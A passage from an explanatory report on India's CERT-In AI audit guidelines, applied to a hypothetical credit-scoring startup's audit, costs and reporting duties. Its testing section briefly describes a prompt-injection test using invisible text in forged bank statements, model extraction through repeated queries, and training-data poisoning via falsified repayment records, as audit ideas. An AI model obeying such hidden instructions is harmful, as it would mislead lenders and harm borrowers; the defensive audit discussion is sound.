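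Having a loan officer decide every refusal, with the score only as advice, is the change most likely to move the system down to moderate. This would be expensive. If lenders refuse 40% of applications and an officer spends five minutes on each refusal, the 320,000 refusals would take about 26,700 hours a year, or the full-time work of 13 people across the 12 lenders. Lenders buy automatic scores to avoid that work, so some officers would click through refusals without reading them. An auditor who found that the typical review lasted four seconds would have good reason to put the system back in the high tier.

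Careful review affects only the autonomy factor. If CERT-In considers this much bank data enough by itself to put a system in the high tier, the startup would also have to hold less of it, for instance by deleting each statement after scoring. Deleting statements conflicts with the requirement to keep prompts traceable, because the startup's prompts contain them.

### Inventory and scope

The startup would first need an up-to-date inventory of its hardware and software, because under the 2025 audit guidelines that inventory determines the audit's scope. The scope covers test and development systems as well as the live service, and includes an assessment of suppliers. Test systems matter because engineers at small companies often copy real customer data onto a test server to track down a bug, and then forget about the copy.

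An AI company's inventory needs items that an ordinary IT department wouldn't think to list, such as training datasets, trained models, prompt templates and the rented language model. CERT-In's July 2025 technical guidelines cover an "AI bill of materials", roughly a list of an AI system's components, according to PIB's *CERT-In* (2026). The 2025 audit guidelines include checking such lists as a type of audit.

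CERT-In wants an internal audit team to vet the scope in consultation with the chief information security officer. A company of 25 is unlikely to have either, so the head of engineering would probably vet a scope they had written themselves. The auditor is also supposed to present the plan to the board and senior management, which is easier for this startup because it only requires a video call with two founders and an investor.

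The startup must also confirm that it developed its software with secure practices. If it didn't, the auditor is supposed to decline to assess the software and tell the startup so in writing, with a copy to CERT-In. Many startups still run code that a founder wrote hurriedly to win the first customer, so this rule could prevent some audits from starting.

### Choosing an auditor

At a company this small, almost everyone has worked on the product, so an independent auditor would have to come from an outside firm, most likely an empanelled one. CERT-In publishes a profile of each empanelled firm that lists its staff and their skills, its tools, and the number of audits it carried out in the past 12 months by category and sector. The startup can use these profiles to look for a firm with experience of AI and lenders. It should then interview the people who will do the work and check their identity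 papers. CERT-In doesn't want auditing firms to send freelancers, interns, new graduates, outside consultants or employees who have handed in their notice.

CERT-In considers it a conflict of interest for one firm to set up a client's security controls and then audit them, so a startup that needs help preparing may have to pay two firms. It also wants the fee not to depend on the audit's outcome or on any report that the problems are closed. Government practice seems to differ, since NICSI (2026), a state-owned company that buys IT services for government departments, lets its auditors invoice only after they have rechecked the repairs and submitted a certificate that the system is safe.

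### Testing

The auditor tests by hand as well as with automated tools, and for a critical application examines both the source code and the running program. The startup should tell only a few key people about the tests so that nobody tightens security just for the audit, though keeping the tests quiet will be hard in an office of 25.

Empanelled auditors must also check compliance with the 2022 Directions in every audit and include the evidence in their report. So even if the startup has no legal duty to commission the audit, it will end up with a written record of how well it complies with the Directions, which are binding. The founders would be wise to check their logs and clocks before the audit.

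The AI audit guidelines add the nine domains. Business Standard names several of them but no specific tests, so the following are only suggestions for this product:

- For model risk, the auditor could submit 200 forged bank statements with invisible text that tells the language model to report a higher salary, and count how many scores rise.
- The auditor could also pose as a lender and see how many queries it takes to build a working copy of the scoring model.
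- For data quality, the auditor could ask who can alter the repayment records used in training. A dishonest loan officer who marked defaulted loans as repaid would be teaching the model to trust bad borrowers.
- For explainability, the auditor could pick 50 refused applicants and ask the startup which figures lowered each score.

Bias is harder to test. To find out whether women score lower than men with the same income and debts, the auditor has to know which applicants are women. The startup may have deliberately not collected that information. It could ask the lenders for it or guess from first names, but guesses would make the result less accurate.

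### Findings, repair and the report

The auditor rates each finding on two standard scales, one from 0 to 10 for severity and one from 0 to 1 for the chance that someone will exploit it. CERT-In also wants each finding matched to public catalogues of software flaws. This works well for an unpatched server but badly for a model that gives women lower scores, which is not a software flaw in the usual sense and has no catalogue entry. The AI audit guidelines may have their own scale for such findings, but the press reports don't mention one.

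The auditor tells the startup about serious flaws as they are found, without waiting for the final report. If the auditor finds that someone has already broken in, CERT-In must also be told immediately.

The audit report gives a deadline for each repair according to the flaw's severity. CERT-In's May 2026 blueprint indicates how short these deadlines could be. According to Mondaq, it suggests 12 hours for internet-facing flaws that attackers are known to exploit and one day for other critical flaws that outsiders can reach. Digital Terminal's *CERT-In Mandates 12-Hour Fix Window as AI-Powered Cyber Threats Escalate* also lists three days for high-value internal systems and five for high-severity flaws. These are recommendations, despite the word "mandates" in that headline, and Mondaq notes that no statutory rule-making power backs the blueprint.

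The startup could probably strip hidden text from uploaded statements within a day. Fixing corrupted training data might take six weeks, because the engineers would have to find the bad records, retrain the model, test it and let 12 lenders check the new scores. Until then the startup could go back to an older model or ask lenders to suspend automatic refusals. If it chose to leave a flaw unfixed, the head of the company would have to authorise that personally.

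The auditor then returns to check the repairs and issues the final report. NICSI's contracts allow 60 days for the first round and another 60 for repairs and rechecking, so the startup could spend up to four months of each year under audit. The auditor reports to CERT-In within five days of completing the audit. One passage of the 2025 audit guidelines refers to sending information in a set format and another to sending the audit report itself, so it would be safer for the founders to assume that CERT-In will see the full report. CERT-In promises to keep what it receives confidential.

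One audit a year is the minimum. Sector regulators can ask for more, and the 2025 audit guidelines mention an organisation's size as one of the grounds. Major changes, but not minor ones, also need an audit before they go live. Switching to a different language model would surely count as major, but routine retraining of the scoring model might not. If the foreign developer retires the version that the startup uses, the startup has to switch by the developer's date, even if no auditor is available.

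### Records for a model the startup can't inspect

The startup can meet CERT-In's traceability requirement for its own scoring model by saving a copy of the data at each retraining, recording which lender supplied which records and who approved them, and computing a hash of the file. A hash is a short string calculated from the file's contents that changes if anyone alters even one character. A year later, an auditor can recompute the hash to check that the data is unchanged, then retrain the model from that data and see whether the scores match.

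The startup can do much less with the rented language model. For each application, it can record the exact prompt, the settings, the version name that the developer reports, the answer, and when it sent the prompt and received the answer. An investigator could use these records to show that the model read a salary of ₹40,000 as ₹400,000, but not why. The startup can't see the model's training data or any hidden instructions that the developer adds. It also might not know if the developer changed the model without changing its name. It could catch some of these changes by running the same 500 test statements every night and comparing the answers with the previous night's.

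Contracts could fill part of the gap. Narayanan and colleagues write that Indian organisations are expected to investigate pre-trained models and outside datasets before relying on them. They add that sector rules, particularly in banking, telecoms and insurance, call for contract terms on audit rights and incident reporting. The 12 lenders can demand such terms from the startup, but the startup has little chance of getting them from a developer with millions of other customers. It may therefore promise the lenders more than its own supplier has promised it.

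The startup could instead download a model and run it on its own servers. It could then fingerprint the model to detect any changes. But most developers of downloadable models don't publish their training data either, and the startup would have to pay for the servers.

It is unclear whether CERT-In would accept an inventory that lists the training data as "not disclosed by supplier", but its 2025 audit guidelines have a rule for a similar problem. When an organisation's website runs on someone else's server, the server's owner is responsible for having the server audited, because the website's owner has no access to it. The website's owner remains responsible for its own data and software. By the same logic, the developer would be responsible for the language model, and the startup for its prompts, its scoring model and its use of the answers. I expect many auditors would find this sensible,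 but CERT-In wrote the rule for web servers, and a lender need not accept the comparison.

The prompts also create a privacy problem. If the startup keeps them for 180 days, the retention period for logs, it will hold the bank statements from about 395,000 applications at any time, and the log will be the most valuable data a thief could steal. The startup can reduce the risk by encrypting the log and by masking names and account numbers before the statements reach the language model. Keeping only a hash of each prompt would be safer, but an investigator could then confirm a prompt only if someone else had kept a copy.

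### Six hours with no night shift

At 11 p.m. on a Saturday, a lender phones the startup's emergency number. Someone has stolen the lender's access key and used it to send thousands of queries, and some of the answers contain other applicants' bank details. The startup must report to CERT-In within six hours of the call, by 5 a.m. on Sunday.

| Time | What the startup does |
|---|---|
| 11 p.m. to midnight | The engineer on call writes down the time of the call, confirms the strange queries in the logs and wakes the head of engineering. |
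| Midnight to 1 a.m. | They cancel the stolen key and copy the logs before restarting anything. If other lenders' keys look suspect, they pause the whole service. |
| 1 to 2 a.m. | They estimate how many applicants' details got out, and check whether the attacker reached the training data or only the answers. |
| 2 to 3 a.m. | The head of engineering compares the facts with the list of reportable incidents and wakes the founder who is CERT-In's named contact. |
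| 3 to 4 a.m. | The founder sends CERT-In a short first report that separates what they know from what they are still checking. |
| 4 to 5 a.m. | They keep this hour in reserve for a bounced email or a late discovery, and start to warn the affected lenders. |

Three people can manage this if they have prepared. The engineer on call needs permission to cut off a paying customer without asking a founder, a way to search the logs from home, and a draft report with most of the company's details already in it. With ten engineers taking turns, each would be on call for about five weeks a year.

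The riskiest moment comes before any of this, when the lender first reports the incident. If the lender had emailed the support address instead, the startup's staff might not have read the message until 9 a.m. on Monday, 34 hours later. The founders could argue that the company noticed the incident only then, but CERT-In could reply that the lender had told the company on Saturday night. Forwarding urgent messages to the on-call engineer's phone costs almost nothing and avoids this dispute.

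### What a year would cost

NICSI's rates are a starting point for estimating the cost of an audit. In April 2026 it set the price of a comprehensive audit by an empanelled firm at ₹10.8 lakh for a small application, ₹13.5 lakh for a medium one and ₹16.2 lakh for a large one, before tax. It measures size in points: three for each user interface, four for each login system, one for each kind of sensitive data, 0.25 for each server and 0.04 for each separate connection to other software. With two interfaces, two login systems, four kinds of sensitive data, 12 servers and ten connections, the startup's application scores 21.4 points, which counts as small because it is under 25.

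A startup's quote could be higher or lower. A single private customer might pay more because NICSI expected to order about 80 audits and the auditor agreed to match the lowest bid. A small company might also pay less, since it may not need some of the 282 points on the government's checklist. NICSI's list of activities includes no AI-specific tests.

The table compares the startup with a firm that sells the same service and has a hundred times its revenue (₹800 crore). The first row uses published prices. All other figures, including wages, are assumptions.

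| Yearly cost | Startup (₹ lakh) | Larger firm (₹ lakh) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security audit | 10.8 | 16.2 | NICSI's small and large rates |
| AI tests by specialists | 6.0 | 12.0 | 20 and 40 days at ₹30,000 a day |
| Audits after major changes | 5.4 | 16.2 | One and two, at half the NICSI rate |
| Staff for records, preparation and repairs | 12.0 | 120.0 | Half a post and five posts, at ₹24 lakh each |
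| Log storage and monitoring | 3.0 | 90.0 | Rough guess |
| Night cover | 5.2 | 60.0 | ₹10,000 a week; part of a night team |
| Total | 42.4 | 314.4 | |
| Share of revenue | 5.3% | 0.4% | |

On these figures, the startup spends about 13 times as large a share of its revenue as the larger firm. The ratio is highest for the audit fee. NICSI's rate for a large application is only 50% higher than for a small one, so the fee is 1.35% of the startup's revenue and 0.02% of the larger firm's. A big company would probably have more than one high-risk system, but even ten audits at the large rate would cost only 0.2% of its revenue.

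The startup's total depends heavily on the guesses. It falls to about 3% of revenue with no major changes, a quarter of a post and unpaid night cover. It rises to about 7.5% if the AI tests cost three times as much and the startup makes two major changes. The yearly audit, the audits after major changes and the night cover make up about half the total and follow from CERT-In's earlier documents. The AI audit guidelines account for roughly the other half, or 2.6% of revenue.

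Whether the startup can afford ₹42.4 lakh depends on its customers. The sum would pay for nearly two engineers at the assumed wage, a serious loss to a team of ten. But spread over 800,000 applications, it adds ₹5.30 to the price of a ₹100 score. Lenders might accept that increase for a service with a clean audit, unless the larger firm offered the same assurance for an extra 40 paise.

### Are there enough auditors?

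CERT-In had 200 empanelled firms in July 2025, when the government also reported more than 9,700 audits of critical sectors, according to IANS's *Centre conducts over 9,700 cybersecurity audits of critical sectors like power, banking*. That is about 49 audits per firm. The number of firms had grown to 231 by January 2026, according to PIB. Nobody has published the number of high-risk AI systems in India, but if 5,000 companies each had one, each empanelled firm would have to do an average of about 22 more audits a year.

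A startup may have less trouble finding an auditor than finding one with AI skills. Most of the empanelled firms' audits in 2025 were in banking and finance, power and energy, and transport, so a credit-scoring startup should be able to find auditors who understand lenders. Far fewer may know how to test a language model for hidden instructions or a scoring model for bias. The government has started a certification programme in AI security, CSPAI, which a minister described to parliament in July (ANI's *India's Cybersecurity Measures Against AI Threats*, 2026). On 20 November, the training company EC-Council announced a certificate for AI governance auditors, which it called the industry's first hands-on one (press release in Business Standard, *EC-Council launches industry's first hands-on AI audit certification*, 2026). EC-Council has a commercial interest in that claim, but it would be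 hard to make if the field already had many trained auditors.

CERT-In's own staffing rules could slow the growth of this expertise. An empanelled firm without an AI specialist can't subcontract the work, and isn't supposed to bring in a freelancer or an outside consultant for two weeks. The rules also exclude new graduates, who may know the most about language models, so the firm has to compete with AI companies to hire experienced people. The startup could get around the shortage by hiring an AI testing specialist separately, as the cost estimate assumes, and giving the results to its empanelled auditor. It should first ask its lenders and the auditor whether they would accept those results as part of the audit.

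## How do India's other rules treat startups and small firms?

Indian rules on cyber security and personal data often make allowances for small firms, usually extra time or less paperwork, but they rarely lower the security standard. CERT-In's no-exemption statement is therefore mostly in line with Indian practice, though the audit requirement may depart from it.

### Extra time under the 2022 Directions

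CERT-In issued the 2022 Directions on 28 April 2022, and they were due to take effect 60 days later, on 27 June. That day, it postponed them for MSMEs until 25 September in an order titled *Extension of timelines for enforcement of Cyber Security Directions* (2022), which gave these firms 150 days to prepare instead of 60. CERT-In said it had considered requests to give MSMEs reasonable time to build the capacity to comply, but it didn't say who had made them.

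The delay for MSMEs covered the Directions as a whole, as Internet Freedom Foundation's *Delaying the inevitable* points out. Until late September, the Directions did not require MSMEs to report an attack within six hours or keep 180 days of logs. Data centres, cloud companies and virtual private network providers got the same extra time only for checking their customers' names and contact details. Unless they were MSMEs themselves, they had to meet the other requirements from June.

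CERT-In gave the delay to every firm that met the government's definition of an MSME. Firms didn't have to apply or show that they were preparing. Recognition as a startup made no difference, so a young company that had spent too much on its own processors to count as an MSME had to comply in June. From 25 September the same Directions applied to firms of every size.

CERT-In's 2022 delay is the closest precedent for giving small firms a later start date under the AI audit guidelines. But planning around another delay would be risky for a founder, because CERT-In announced the 2022 one on the last possible day.

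### The 15 controls for MSMEs

CERT-In's main security document for small firms is its *15 Elemental Cyber Defense Controls for Micro, Small, and Medium Enterprises (MSMEs)* (2025). It contains 45 recommendations, most of them basic, such as installing firewalls, using licensed antivirus software, testing backups, applying patches and training staff twice a year. Another is to change all default passwords before putting a system into use. CERT-In had given MSMEs this advice 13 months before the official complained, in October 2026, that most firms still used default passwords.

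The controls are a minimum and don't replace any fuller duty. CERT-In writes that MSMEs "must go beyond these baseline controls" according to their own risks. It also tells auditors to make clear to the client that they have checked only minimum requirements.

Several of the recommendations are for small firms to follow the general rules. MSMEs should report incidents within six hours and keep logs in India for 180 days, as the 2022 Directions require. They should also follow the guidelines and directions that CERT-In and other regulators issue. These include the AI audit guidelines, so an MSME would have to follow those to meet all 45 recommendations. CERT-In presumably didn't have AI audits in mind when it wrote that line in September 2025, but the line makes it hard to argue that a small firm needs only the 15 controls.

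CERT-In does relax how an MSME organises its security around the controls. The firm can put one person in charge of security, and its written policy should suit its "scale and operations". It can assess itself against the list, and it "may" also have an empanelled auditor carry out a baseline audit at least once a year. Deccan Chronicle's *15 Elemental Cyber Defense Controls to Secure MSMEs* describes this audit as a recommendation. CERT-In's document isn't entirely consistent, because another item recommends a yearly vulnerability check by an independent third party without using "may".

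None of the 45 recommendations deals with AI models. If the credit-scoring startup from the previous section had a baseline audit, the auditor would check its backups and administrator accounts but would have no reason to test whether its model follows instructions hidden in a bank statement. The startup could pass the audit even if anyone could fool the model by adding such instructions with a PDF editor.

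### The startup clause in the data protection law

Of these rules, the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023 comes closest to giving startups a real exemption. The Act regulates "data fiduciaries", the organisations that decide why and how to process personal data. Their duties include obtaining consent, giving notice, keeping data secure, reporting breaches and erasing data that has served its purpose, according to The Hitavada's *Newsrooms, journalists not covered under DPDP Act, say Govt sources* (2026). The main duties begin on 13 May 2027 (TaxGuru's *DPDP Act 2023* sets out the phases).

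*Section 17(3) in The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (Indian Kanoon, 2023) lets the central government issue an official notice excusing certain firms or classes of firms, "including startups", from five of the Act's provisions.

| Provision | Duty that the government can lift |
|---|---|
| Section 5 | Tell people what data the firm wants, and why, when asking for consent |
| Section 8(3) | Keep data accurate and complete if the firm will use it to make a decision about someone or pass it to another data fiduciary |
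| Section 8(7) | Erase data when the person withdraws consent or the purpose has ended |
| Section 10 | Meet the extra duties of a "significant" data fiduciary, such as appointing a data protection officer and an independent data auditor |
| Section 11 | Give people, on request, a summary of their data and of who has received it |

The list of exemptions doesn't cover data security, so an exempted startup would still have to take reasonable safeguards against breaches (section 8(5)) and report any breach to the Data Protection Board and the people affected (section 8(6)). It would also still need consent wherever the Act requires it. The maximum penalty for inadequate safeguards is ₹250 crore for a firm of any size, although the Board must consider how a penalty would affect the firm before setting the amount.

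The government must consider the volume and nature of the personal data involved, so a startup wouldn't qualify just by being young. The law firm ELP therefore describes the clause as a proportionality exemption in *Government Exemptions and the Balance between Privacy and State Interests* (2026). A startup that holds the email addresses of 2,000 customers has a much better case for relief than one that holds bank statements from hundreds of thousands of loan applicants. CERT-In's risk tiers also depend partly on the data.

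Under this clause, a startup must be a private limited company, a partnership firm or a limited liability partnership, incorporated in India and recognised by the government. The Act uses the startup department's criteria, so the higher limits of February 2026 also enlarged the group that the government could exempt. Older deep-tech companies now qualify too if they can document features such as heavy research spending and new intellectual property (Quasa, *DPIIT डीप-टेक मान्यता*, 2026). The clause doesn't mention MSMEs, but the government could notify them as a separate class.

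The government doesn't appear to have exempted any class of startups under the DPDP Act by notification yet. Digital India's *Simplified compliance framework for start-ups and certain data fiduciaries* and Construction World's *DPDP Act Introduces Simplified Compliance For Start-Ups* both refer to a simplified framework under the Act and its rules, but neither identifies a class of startups that has received an exemption. An order under the Act that India Briefing reported on in October 2026 covered consent for children and people with disabilities, and data audits. There has been little urgency because the duties an exemption would lift haven't taken effect.

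Section 17(5) gives the government a broader power. Within five years of the Act's commencement, it can suspend any provision, which could include the security duty, for any class of data fiduciaries for a set period, according to the text on Indian Kanoon. In *Same rules different realities* (2025), ELP calls this power particularly significant for MSMEs but describes their position as "exemptions in theory, strenuous compliance in practice". Handling requests to correct data, for example, means digitising work that many small firms never designed with data protection in mind. The power may also be changed or struck down, because the Supreme Court is considering a constitutional challenge to the Act's exemptions, although the main concern in Anandan (2026), *India’s GDPR-Inspired Privacy Law Leaves State Power Unchecked*, is the state's use of them.

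Even the narrower clause covers more than paperwork. A firm that doesn't have to erase old bank statements may keep them for years, so a breach would expose more data. The accuracy duty overlaps with data quality, which is part of CERT-In's AI audit. Section 10 also includes an audit, so Indian law would let the government excuse a startup from one. But section 10 applies only to firms the government has designated as significant, which probably include few startups.

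The clause might also do little for startups that sell to large companies. When the credit-scoring startup reads a bank statement for a lender, the lender has decided why to process it, so the lender is probably the data fiduciary. The startup's obligations for that work would come mostly from its contract, which a government exemption wouldn't change. If the startup also reused the statements to train its own model, it would probably be a data fiduciary for the training.

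### The India AI Governance Guidelines

The IT ministry released its AI governance guidelines on 5 November 2025, nearly a year before CERT-In issued the AI audit guidelines. The *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) describe a framework "supported by voluntary measures", and one of their seven principles is "innovation over restraint". According to PIB's official summary, *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), the drafting committee advised regulators to choose the least burdensome instrument that would work and to avoid compliance-heavy requirements, such as licences and mandatory approvals, unless they were necessary. Amal Mohanty, one of the lead authors, told DW that India favours self-regulation, in contrast to the European Union's AI Act.

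A founder could reasonably quote these passages against CERT-In, especially against the common requirements, since a nine-domain audit of a tool that suggests newsletter headlines is hard to describe as the least burdensome option. The passages are less useful against the rule for high-risk systems. The committee recommended obligations proportional to an organisation's function, the risk and the due diligence expected of it, and did not list size as a factor. It also recommended an Indian system for classifying AI risks and mandatory human oversight in sensitive sectors. Jitin Prasada, a junior IT minister, said the guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI, according to ANI's *India AI Governance Guidelines*.

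The committee mostly recommended financial help for small firms. Creative First lists tax rebates, subsidised access to AI processors for MSMEs, sector-specific toolkits, and AI-linked loans through SIDBI, a state development bank for small industry, and Mudra, a government small-business loan scheme. These measures would make it cheaper to build or adopt AI. None is specifically for audits, though a loan could pay for one and a toolkit might include templates for the records auditors ask to see.

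The government also has a practical reason not to treat startups as low-risk. PIB reports that nearly 90% of Indian startups use AI in some form. A general exemption would leave out many of the firms the AI audit guidelines are meant for, including some whose systems decide who gets a loan or a medical appointment.

### The AI law that hasn't appeared

In December 2025 the Indian government told parliament that it didn't need a single AI law across all sectors at that stage. But by July 2026 S. Krishnan, the ministry's top civil servant, was saying that India might need a new law and that the time for one was "getting right" (Kumar, 2026, *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*).

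On 8 October, IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month, focused on AI safety and deepfakes (IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026)). On 23 October he said AI's risks now justified a law, but he gave no draft obligations, and the paper was by then due only in the "coming weeks" (EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026)).

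The paper still hadn't appeared on 6 December, about four weeks after its original deadline. The ministry attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).

So there is no official proposal yet on how an AI law would treat small firms. When Vaishnaw announced the paper, startups came up as suppliers. Aryan (2026) reports in *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw* that the government plans to approve a list of startups and other companies that can bid for AI projects in central and state departments. Vaishnaw also wanted industry to have a large role in implementing the regulations.

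Parliament could pass a law making the AI audits compulsory, with a start date and a penalty. It could also exempt startups, and CERT-In would have to respect that exemption regardless of its November guidelines. Until the paper comes out, startups have no good evidence for either outcome.

### Security duties or paperwork?

The table compares the allowances that these rules make, or would let the government make.

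| Rule | Relief | Who can get it | Effect on security duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 Directions | 90 more days to comply | MSMEs | Suspended until 25 September 2022, then the same for all |
| 15 controls | A simpler starting point and an optional baseline audit | MSMEs | None, as binding duties still apply |
| Data protection law, section 17(3) | Fewer duties on notice, accuracy, erasure and access | Firms the government notifies, including startups | Safeguards and breach reporting remain |
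| Data protection law, section 17(5) | Suspension of any provision for a set period | Any class the government notifies | Could suspend them |
| AI governance guidelines | Loans, tax rebates and cheaper computing, as recommendations | Mainly MSMEs | None |

India usually relaxes paperwork and deadlines for startups and small firms. Section 17(3), the clearest permanent concession, does not lift the security duty, though the government could have included it. One exception is the stock exchange's circular on security audits, which excuses small brokerages from listing the CERT-In guidelines and advisories they have implemented. Section 17(5) could go much further if the government used it that way.

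The lack of a startup exemption fits this pattern if an audit counts as a security duty, which is debatable because an audit involves both testing and paperwork. Testing whether an attack can make a lending model leak borrowers' records is clearly security work. Writing up nine domains, documenting the reasons for a risk tier and presenting the plan to the board are closer to the tasks that Indian rules tend to lighten for small firms.

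CERT-In's own documents differ most on how to treat small firms. In 2025 it told MSMEs that they "may" have a baseline audit of their ordinary IT systems. In 2026 it ruled out any relaxation for a small firm's high-risk AI. The higher stakes may well justify the difference. But a startup that asked CERT-In to keep the tests and shorten the required paperwork would be asking for a kind of relief that India has often given.

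## How have Indian industry and startups reacted?

A month after CERT-In issued the AI audit guidelines, no startup is known to have responded publicly to the no-exemption statement. There is also no known response to the guidelines as a whole from Nasscom, India's main technology industry association, or from the Data Security Council of India (DSCI), a data protection body Nasscom set up. Startup associations, law firms and the Internet Freedom Foundation may have commented in client notes, newsletters or social media posts that got little attention.

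This silence doesn't show that companies accept the guidelines. A startup that plans to ignore them has no reason to criticize them, and many founders have probably never heard of them. A company that sells software to banks may also keep quiet because its customers would notice complaints about security audits.

The guidelines also gave companies little to object to, since they set no start date or penalty. CERT-In's 2022 Directions carried a possible prison term and were due to take effect in 60 days, and the first major trade group objected within a week of their release. The telecom regulator's draft AI guidelines were open for comment until late November, which gave trade groups a reason to respond, while Business Standard described CERT-In's document as already final.

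### Nasscom and DSCI before the guidelines

Nasscom made its most relevant statement on 18 June 2026, after it held a closed-door meeting with the UN human rights office's project on technology companies. Startups took part. Nasscom said it wanted AI governance frameworks to be "workable on the ground" and that India had experience of deploying technology where resources are scarce, according to IANS's *Nasscom calls for practical implementation of AI governance* (2026). The statement was about AI governance in general, though Nasscom could use the same words to ask for lighter audits for small firms.

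Nasscom may find it hard to take a firm position on the no-exemption statement. Its members include large IT services companies, which could sell compliance work to other firms, and startups, which would have to pay for it.

DSCI published a guide to legal liability for AI agents on 30 October, five days before CERT-In released its guidelines. The guide discusses who bears the consequences when an agent built from several vendors' parts acts on its own, according to Rediff's *DSCI Releases India-Focused AI Liability Guide For Agentic AI* (2026). DSCI called the guide a live discussion paper and invited feedback from industry. A startup worried about being liable for a language model it rents could raise that in its feedback.

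### The 2022 dispute over six-hour reporting

The loudest objections to the 2022 Directions came from large foreign companies. On 5 May 2022 the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a Washington trade association whose members include many of the biggest technology firms, asked CERT-In to extend the reporting limit from six hours to 72. It also thought the list of reportable incidents was too broad because it included scanning and probing. Outsiders scan internet-connected systems all the time, so a company that took the list literally could be constantly reporting harmless events.

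On 26 May, ITI and ten other groups, including the US Chamber of Commerce and the software industry group BSA, repeated the request for a 72-hour deadline. They warned that the rules could make it harder to do business in India. Their members work in many countries and save money when every government sets the same deadline. None of the 11 groups was an Indian startup association.

CERT-In kept the six-hour limit. It made its main concessions in FAQs published on 18 May, which narrowed which incidents firms had to report. The FAQs also said firms could store logs abroad if they could still produce them for CERT-In, although the Directions themselves require logs to stay in India. In June, CERT-In gave MSMEs three more months to comply.

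Providers of virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location and browsing, objected instead to the Directions' requirement that they keep customers' names and contact details for five years. Several had built their business on keeping no such records. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then a junior IT minister, said providers unwilling to follow the rules would have to leave. ExpressVPN removed its servers from India in early June 2022, and NordVPN and Surfshark did the same soon after.

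Few small Indian firms objected as publicly. SnTHostings, a hosting company that also sold VPN services, was an exception. It challenged the Directions in the Delhi High Court in September 2022 with legal help from the Internet Freedom Foundation.

In 2022, companies got more time and a narrower reading of the rules, but the main duties stayed in place. If CERT-In does the same again, a startup association would be more likely to get a later start date or a narrow definition of "AI-related security incident" than an exemption for high-risk systems.

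### Patching deadlines and supplier rules in 2026

The repair deadlines in CERT-In's May 2026 blueprint revived the argument about timing. CERT-In set standing deadlines for each category of system, whereas the US cyber security agency usually sets a deadline for each flaw. According to an article on longform.social, a commentator named Gogia said Western governments had largely avoided CERT-In's approach. He thought it looked aggressive only because other countries had yet to catch up.

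Another commentator, Kaushik, saw a practical problem for multinationals, whose worldwide service contracts often allow more time than CERT-In does. Kaushik was talking about large companies, but the mismatch could affect startups too. A startup that rents servers from a global cloud provider can't fix the provider's software itself, and may have to wait until the contract requires the provider to act.

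In June, CERT-In issued guidelines asking technology suppliers, including software vendors and cloud companies, to test their products with AI, disclose critical flaws immediately and release patches faster. Sunil Sharma, who runs Indian sales for Sophos, a company that sells protection against cyberattackers, welcomed the guidelines. "Attackers are not waiting for vendors to get their house in order," he said, as quoted in Visit in Rajasthan's *CERT-In calls for AI-assisted security testing, faster patches*.

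The clearest warning about startups also came in June, when Shah predicted in *CERT-In Cybersecurity Norms*, an article for stock market investors, that the supplier guidelines would put immediate pressure on the profit margins of startups and of small and mid-sized technology firms. These firms would have to improve their security systems and move staff to compliance work. Shah stressed that the cost is ongoing because monitoring and testing never end. Large IT services companies already have most of the necessary procedures, and some could earn money by providing them to others.

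Shah's article gives no figures and quotes no company, so it is weak evidence of what the June guidelines cost anyone. Its reasoning still applies to AI audits, which also involve recurring work and some costs that barely depend on a firm's size. Shah added that firms relying on government or banking contracts would have to comply, which implies that customers would enforce what CERT-In had only recommended.

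### Comments on the October advisory

The experts who commented in October on CERT-In's warning about AI agents all worked for companies that sell security or digital services. Business Standard quoted four of them on 16 October, the day after the advisory.

| Speaker | Company | Main point |
|---|---|---|
| Rajesh Chhabra | Acronis, security | An agent that logs in with a valid password sets off no alarm |
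| Ganesh Iyer | Trellix, security | Buyers of AI defences should demand proof that the product can spot misuse of a valid login |
| Sunil Sharma | Sophos, security | Each agent needs its own identity and as little access as possible, and firms should keep logs and rehearse for an attack at 2 a.m. |
| Atul Arya | Blackstraw, digital services | Agents can act freely on low-risk tasks that are easy to undo, but a human must stay involved in anything consequential or irreversible |

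Much of this advice also appears in the AI audit guidelines, which CERT-In issued 19 days later. Sharma's call for logs and continuous monitoring matches two of the requirements. Arya's distinction resembles two of the factors used to set the risk tiers, autonomy and reversibility. This overlap suggests that such companies would approve of the guidelines if asked. It doesn't show that the vendors influenced CERT-In, because these recommendations are standard in the industry.

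None of the four referred to small firms. A startup would find their advice harder to follow, particularly the 2 a.m. rehearsal, which requires somebody to be available at that hour. Security vendors have little reason to ask for a startup exemption, since it would reduce the number of companies that need their products.

### Auditors and law firms

Auditing firms have an even more direct interest, and the way they promoted CERT-In's earlier guidelines may indicate how they will present the new ones. CyberNX, an empanelled auditor, says in its guide to the 2025 audit guidelines that every organisation, public or private, must have a yearly audit by an empanelled firm. CERT-In's own wording doesn't make the guidelines binding on every organisation. A founder who gets a similar pitch about AI audits should ask the auditor which law makes them compulsory.

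Lawyers have also treated CERT-In's advice as more than optional. A May 2026 legal commentary on Mondaq about the April advisory on frontier AI argued that preparing for AI incidents was becoming "a baseline compliance expectation", even though CERT-In had called the document an advisory. Law firms earn fees by helping clients meet such expectations, but they may still be right, because a customer or a court can judge a company against a standard that carries no penalty of its own. If lawyers read the AI audit guidelines the same way, many startups will first hear of the no-exemption statement from a lawyer who recommends compliance.

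### Calls for stricter checks

Some commentators with less commercial interest had asked for independent checks before CERT-In acted. On 22 October, Ravindran and Joshi (2026) recalled in *The urgency for a large, well-armed AI defence force* that they had argued a month earlier for independent checks of AI systems, tiered rules on access and mandatory incident reporting. B. Ravindran, a computer scientist at IIT Madras, chaired the committee that drafted the India AI Governance Guidelines. Founders who cite that committee's preference for light regulation will probably be told that its chair has since called for mandatory reporting and outside checks. The article's summary of these two demands doesn't mention firm size.

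In *The new rules of cybersecurity*, a Business Standard column published on 27 October 2026, Ajay Tyagi, a former chairman of the securities regulator SEBI, and Basu Chandola argued for assessing AI systems but thought that relying mainly on periodic audits and scheduled repairs might no longer be enough. They pointed out that eMudhra's weak keys had gone unnoticed despite independent audits, and that AI lets attackers find and use such flaws faster. They also cited a 2025 survey by DSCI and the security company Palo Alto Networks, in which nearly 79% of respondents planned to use AI in their cyber security work but only about 8% said they had fully done so.

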